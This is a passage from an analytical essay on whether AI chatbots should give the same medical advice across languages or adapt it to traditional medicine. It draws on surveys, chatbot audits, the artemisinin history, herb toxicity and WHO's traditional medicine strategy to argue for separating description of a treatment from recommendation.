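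However, these examples all come from within biomedicine. The American and German guidelines draw on the same research about fractures and differ in how they apply it. A Tibetan diagnosis of excess phlegm isn't based on that research, so someone who wants a model to recommend the Tibetan treatment needs a further argument that it helps.

One such argument is that people can only use the care they have. Health Policy Watch reports that in some countries traditional medicine is often the only care available to much of the population. Someone there can't follow a model's advice to see a specialist. This is a good reason for a model to check what care is within reach, and for a mild cough a familiar home remedy may be enough. But a herb is no more effective against malaria where clinics are scarce.

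A third argument is that a tradition could change when people learn about it from models trained mostly on other text. Zheng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond transparency*, warn of "theory erosion" in Chinese medicine. Concepts such as damp-heat don't match anything a machine can easily measure, and the meaning of a sign such as a slippery pulse depends on the other signs present. A model may explain such terms fluently while interpreting them through ideas from outside the tradition. As more people rely on models to explain and translate these concepts, the simplified versions could gradually replace the originals.

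Zheng and colleagues argue this but don't measure it. The erosion might begin with answers like ChatGPT's, which present "preventing liver fibrosis" as a Chinese treatment principle. To show that it spreads, researchers would need something like a comparison of students' case notes from before and after a year of using a chatbot. Practitioners also disagree over syndromes, which makes it harder to say what the undistorted answer would be.

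They propose that a good explanation should reflect how the model really reached its answer, meet the practitioner's needs, make sense within Chinese medical theory, and preserve the tradition's identity. That standard is reasonable for the student's question but not enough for the patient's or the parent's, because an explanation could meet all four conditions and still support a treatment that doesn't work.

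### The case for consistency

Supporters of giving the same medical advice in every language argue from biology. A malaria parasite responds to a drug in the same way whatever the patient believes, so changing the language of the question shouldn't change the treatment. Most makers of multilingual medical tests assume this when they translate the questions and keep the original answers. One such test, XLingHealth, used the English answers as the standard, and the paper introducing it warned that wrong or incomplete health information can be fatal.

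Bui and colleagues object that these researchers assume that consistency helps instead of showing it. The XLingHealth team concluded that it is "better to ask in English" without checking whether the English answers were more useful to the people asking.

A consistent rule can allow for biological differences between places, such as parasites resisting different drugs in different regions. "Use a drug that still kills the local parasites" is the same advice in Kampala and Phnom Penh, even though the drug may differ.

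The case also relies on biomedical treatments being better tested, which on the whole they are, partly because researchers have had far more money to test them. According to Mexico Business News' *WHO's Global Health Vision Aims to Bridge Science, Tradition*, WHO puts traditional medicine's share of global health research funding at under 1%. Tido von Schoen-Angerer, a physician who heads a coalition for traditional and complementary care, told Health Policy Watch that the evidence is very good for acupuncture, mindfulness and certain herbs, and weaker for other practices. This is a generous view of the evidence for acupuncture, which in many trials does little better than a sham version.

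An untested remedy may turn out to work, and artemisinin is the best-known example. In 1967 China launched a secret project to find new malaria drugs. Scientists went through more than 2,000 recipes in old medical texts and tested extracts from over 100 plants on rodents with malaria, according to WHO's *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* (2019). *Artemisia annua* appeared in several of the recipes. A fourth-century handbook advises soaking the plant in water and wringing out the juice, which gave the chemist Tu Youyou the idea of preparing the plant extract at low temperature.

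The old texts supplied the candidates, and testing showed which one worked. Tu needed the handbook's own instructions, so a model that replaced them with modern pharmacology would not have helped her. Recommending all 2,000 recipes to patients would still have harmed them.

A biomedical treatment is also not necessarily a tested one. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) describes treatments that many patients in India have come to expect: antibiotics for a cold, drugs to stop diarrhoea in a toddler, and an injection for a tension headache. All three come from biomedicine but go against clinical guidelines. A model that recommended them would show a strong Western default and give bad advice.

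A final argument for recommending tested treatments in every language is fairness. If a model recommends a tested drug for a child whose father writes in English and an untested herb for one whose father writes in Yoruba, the second child gets worse care because of the father's language. At the World Health Assembly in 2025, a Polish delegate speaking for the European Union urged WHO to oppose harmful or ineffective practices "disguised as alternative medicines".

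The two cases mostly apply to different requests, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model should not answer the Tibetan student with metformin just because ACT works everywhere, or withhold ACT from a child for fear of eroding Chinese medical theory. The warfarin patient's request is the hardest because he has asked for something from one system while depending on the other.

### What doctors, researchers and anthropologists prefer

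Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between the two positions. They also asked 11 open models to choose, instructing them to answer as a member of each profession.

| Profession | People surveyed | People choosing consistency (%) | Models choosing consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7 | 83.6 |
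| Language technology | 121 | 61.2 | 80.0 |

Medical professionals were divided by country too. In the United States 57% chose adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. When the models played doctors, they reproduced little of this disagreement, so a developer who asked a model what doctors want would get an answer that overstated how much doctors agree.

The survey's wording makes its results hard to apply. Under the adaptation option, an answer should follow the medical practices of the culture that the question's language belongs to. But a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or from a village in Mexico, so someone could support local advice and still reject language as a way of guessing where a person lives. Respondents made roughly this point in eight of the 44 relevant comments. The most common view, in 13 comments, was that the medical content should stay the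 same while the way of communicating it changes, and neither option allowed for that.

All the respondents also came from three rich Western countries. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger part in care. That is plausible, but a survey in India or Ghana could also find patients tired of being offered less than Europeans get.

### Harm from remedies and delay

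A model can repeat a traditional remedy accurately and still put the user at risk, because some herbs are toxic and others interact with drugs. *Aristolochia* plants, which practitioners have used in several Chinese formulas, contain acids that can destroy the kidneys and cause cancer of the urinary tract. St John's wort, a European herb for low mood, speeds up the breakdown of many drugs, including the contraceptive pill and a medicine that prevents rejection of a transplanted organ.

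A harmless remedy can also do damage if it delays a treatment that works. Malaria is the clearest case because it can kill a child within days. Some people in malaria-affected areas drink tea made from *Artemisia annua*, the plant that contains artemisinin, the basis of the standard drug. WHO opposes this because the amount of active ingredient varies and is often too low to kill all the parasites, so the infection can return. A child who feels better after drinking the tea may therefore reach the clinic later, when the illness is more severe. Widespread use could also help parasites become resistant to artemisinin.

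WHO also explains that people turn to the tea because ACTs are hard to find, expensive or of poor quality in some places. A chatbot that tells a parent not to use the tea should therefore also tell her where she might get a genuine drug, perhaps from a public clinic or a community health worker.

### Chatbots that give unproven remedies equal space

Chatbots can also make unproven treatments look better than they are. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026).

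AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time* notes that the researchers designed the questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation, so these figures don't mean that half of everyday medical answers are bad. The chatbots are also nearly two years old.

One question asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer. According to Futurism's *AI Chatbots Telling Cancer Patients to Try Useless Woo-Woo Treatments*, the answers included a warning that these therapies were unproven, yet discussed special diets, herbs and acupuncture as seriously as chemotherapy itself. This "false balance", as the researchers called it, is the reverse of a Western default, and it occurred even though cancer was one of the two subjects on which the chatbots did best.

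Models don't share a single default on drugs either. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, reports that models from different developers vary widely in how cautious they are about medicines. Its researchers conclude that the caution reflects design choices, not the medical evidence. The variation suggests that some models are more or less cautious than the evidence warrants, but differences in training data could also cause that, even if no developer chose it.

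### Advice that people ignore

Patients don't benefit from good advice if they reject it. In July 2024, Raghunath and colleagues showed 200 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of invented chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both conversations in each pair reached the same diagnosis, but one recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines and the other recommended what an Indian doctor might well prescribe. Participants chose the advice they would accept.

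Based on their choices for the three illnesses, 54% of the first 100 participants preferred the familiar treatment, which is close enough to half that the difference could be chance. Participants with a university degree were much more likely to prefer the guideline advice (64%) than those who had finished their education at school (28%). Several people saw advice to rest as no treatment, and one asked why he would take time off work to see a doctor who only told him to go home.

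For the other 100 participants, the researchers added a sentence or two to the guideline advice. For the cold, the chatbot explained that its treatment was preferable to antibiotics, which are for bacterial infections. For the toddler, it said that the usual medicine can stop diarrhoea quickly but that doctors don't recommend it for children under two. In this group, 85% preferred the guideline advice.

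The result is encouraging because only the explanation of the treatment changed. But the added sentences also criticised the rival chatbot's advice, which participants could see alongside the explanation. A patient at home would see one answer and compare it with her memory of what her doctor usually does. The study also measured what people said they would accept, not what they did when ill. The evidence of harm from ill-fitting advice is therefore much weaker than the evidence that some herbs damage kidneys.

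None of the three illnesses involved traditional medicine, and the same approach might not work when people are attached to a remedy because of their religion or identity. This would be easy to test with *Artemisia* tea. One group of parents could read "Use ACT", and another could read that the tea comes from the same plant as the drug but is often too weak to cure malaria.

### WHO's policy on traditional medicine and AI

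WHO's member states adopted a traditional medicine strategy for 2025–2034 on 26 May 2025 (WHO, *WHA78 traditional medicine takes centre stage*, 2025). WHO said the strategy implies no preference for traditional medicine over biomedicine. It encourages countries to bring traditional treatments into their health systems, but only if scientific evidence supports them.

The European Union worried about quality and safety, while a delegate from Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, objected that the draft strategy favoured Western science over Indigenous ways of knowing. The delegate also objected that requiring scientific proof could displace practices rooted in land and spirituality. The strategy calls for research but provides no funding for it, so many remedies will probably stay untested for years.

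WHO's December 2024 draft contains principles that could guide a chatbot's developer. Decisions to use traditional medicine should rest on the best available evidence of safety and effectiveness, along with factors such as cost and whether people find the treatment acceptable. Patients have a right to make their own health decisions, so they need support to make informed choices. Traditional products for medical use should meet the same strict regulatory standards as other products. Under these principles, the man on warfarin may choose to take a herb, but he needs to know about the risk of bleeding first.

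In the draft, WHO also planned to develop AI tools for traditional medicine that would serve practitioners and consumers as well as governments. *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025), from WHO and the United Nations agency for digital technology, ITU, warns that a shortage of good data could lead models to make inaccurate statements, and that AI built without regard for traditional medicine could lead people to undervalue it. It calls for shared benchmarks and for monitoring after release, partly to catch remedies that interact in unexpected ways. It also describes a trade-off between local systems, which may vary in quality, and global ones, which may not fit local practice.

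India's ministry for traditional medicine helped fund this brief, which is mainly about how to introduce AI into the field responsibly. It is more useful to a developer planning a tool for Ayurvedic clinics than to one deciding what a general model should tell the mother in Uganda.

### Describing a treatment and recommending it

Tibbe-AG's answers would be clearer with separate headings for what a tradition teaches and how well its treatments work. The same headings could help all three people here. The student, for example, would get the Tibetan prescription in the terms of Tibetan medicine, with any evidence about it under a separate heading.

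*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) supports a similar division of labour within biomedicine. It distinguishes knowing the medical literature from working out which treatment would be best for a particular patient. It suggests that a chatbot could, for example, provide a list of the risks and benefits of statins that someone has verified, and leave the decision to the patient and the doctor.

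To check whether a model keeps description and recommendation apart, researchers need a way to classify what it writes. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, has a scheme that would transfer well. It records what an answer does with a treatment, whatever the person or program doing the classifying thinks of that treatment. These invented replies to the man on warfarin show how it would work:

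| Reply | Class |
|---|---|
| "Chinese medicine uses danshen to move stagnant blood." | Neutral |
| "You could try danshen if your doctor agrees." | Recommended |
| "Options include danshen, which can cause bleeding with warfarin." | Neutral |
| "Don't take danshen while you are on warfarin." | Advised against |

A fourth class, "mixed", covers an answer that recommends one use of a treatment and warns this person against another. The second reply counts as a recommendation even though it is conditional, which seems right, because many people will remember the herb and forget about the doctor. The third reply describes the herb and states its risk but doesn't tell this man to avoid it, so he could still be in danger even if both statements are accurate.

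The cancer answers in Tiller and colleagues' audit had the same weakness. The word "unproven" may do little to warn readers in a long, respectful description. When delay could kill someone, the model should begin with the treatment that works and make clear that the alternative can't replace it. The mother in Uganda shouldn't have to read about the history of *Artemisia* before she learns that her child needs a test today.

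The evidence statement also has to distinguish remedies that failed in trials from remedies that nobody has tested properly. "There is no evidence for this herb" could mean either. Traditional medicine gets so little research money that the second will often be true, and "no good trials have tested this" would be clearer. The same standard should apply to drugs. If a model rejects a herb for lack of trials but recommends an antibiotic for a cold, the evidence doesn't support its preference for the drug.

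Evidence grades suit a tradition's treatments better than its theory. Trials can show whether Four Gentlemen Decoction relieves loose stools, but not whether the patient had "spleen qi deficiency" in the Chinese medical sense. If a model grades the theory as well as the treatment, it will translate qi into something measurable, which is the distortion Zheng and colleagues fear. It can avoid this by reporting the theory as what practitioners believe and grading only claims about what happens to patients.

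Researchers could test the proposal with many versions of the three requests. Specialists in each tradition would score the descriptions, doctors and pharmacists would score the safety advice, and a third group would classify each treatment as recommended, neutral or advised against. A good model would describe the Tibetan prescription to the student without recommending it, advise the man against danshen, and recommend ACT to the mother. Researchers would then need to ask ordinary users what they would do after reading the answers, because readers may take even a careful description as a recommendation.
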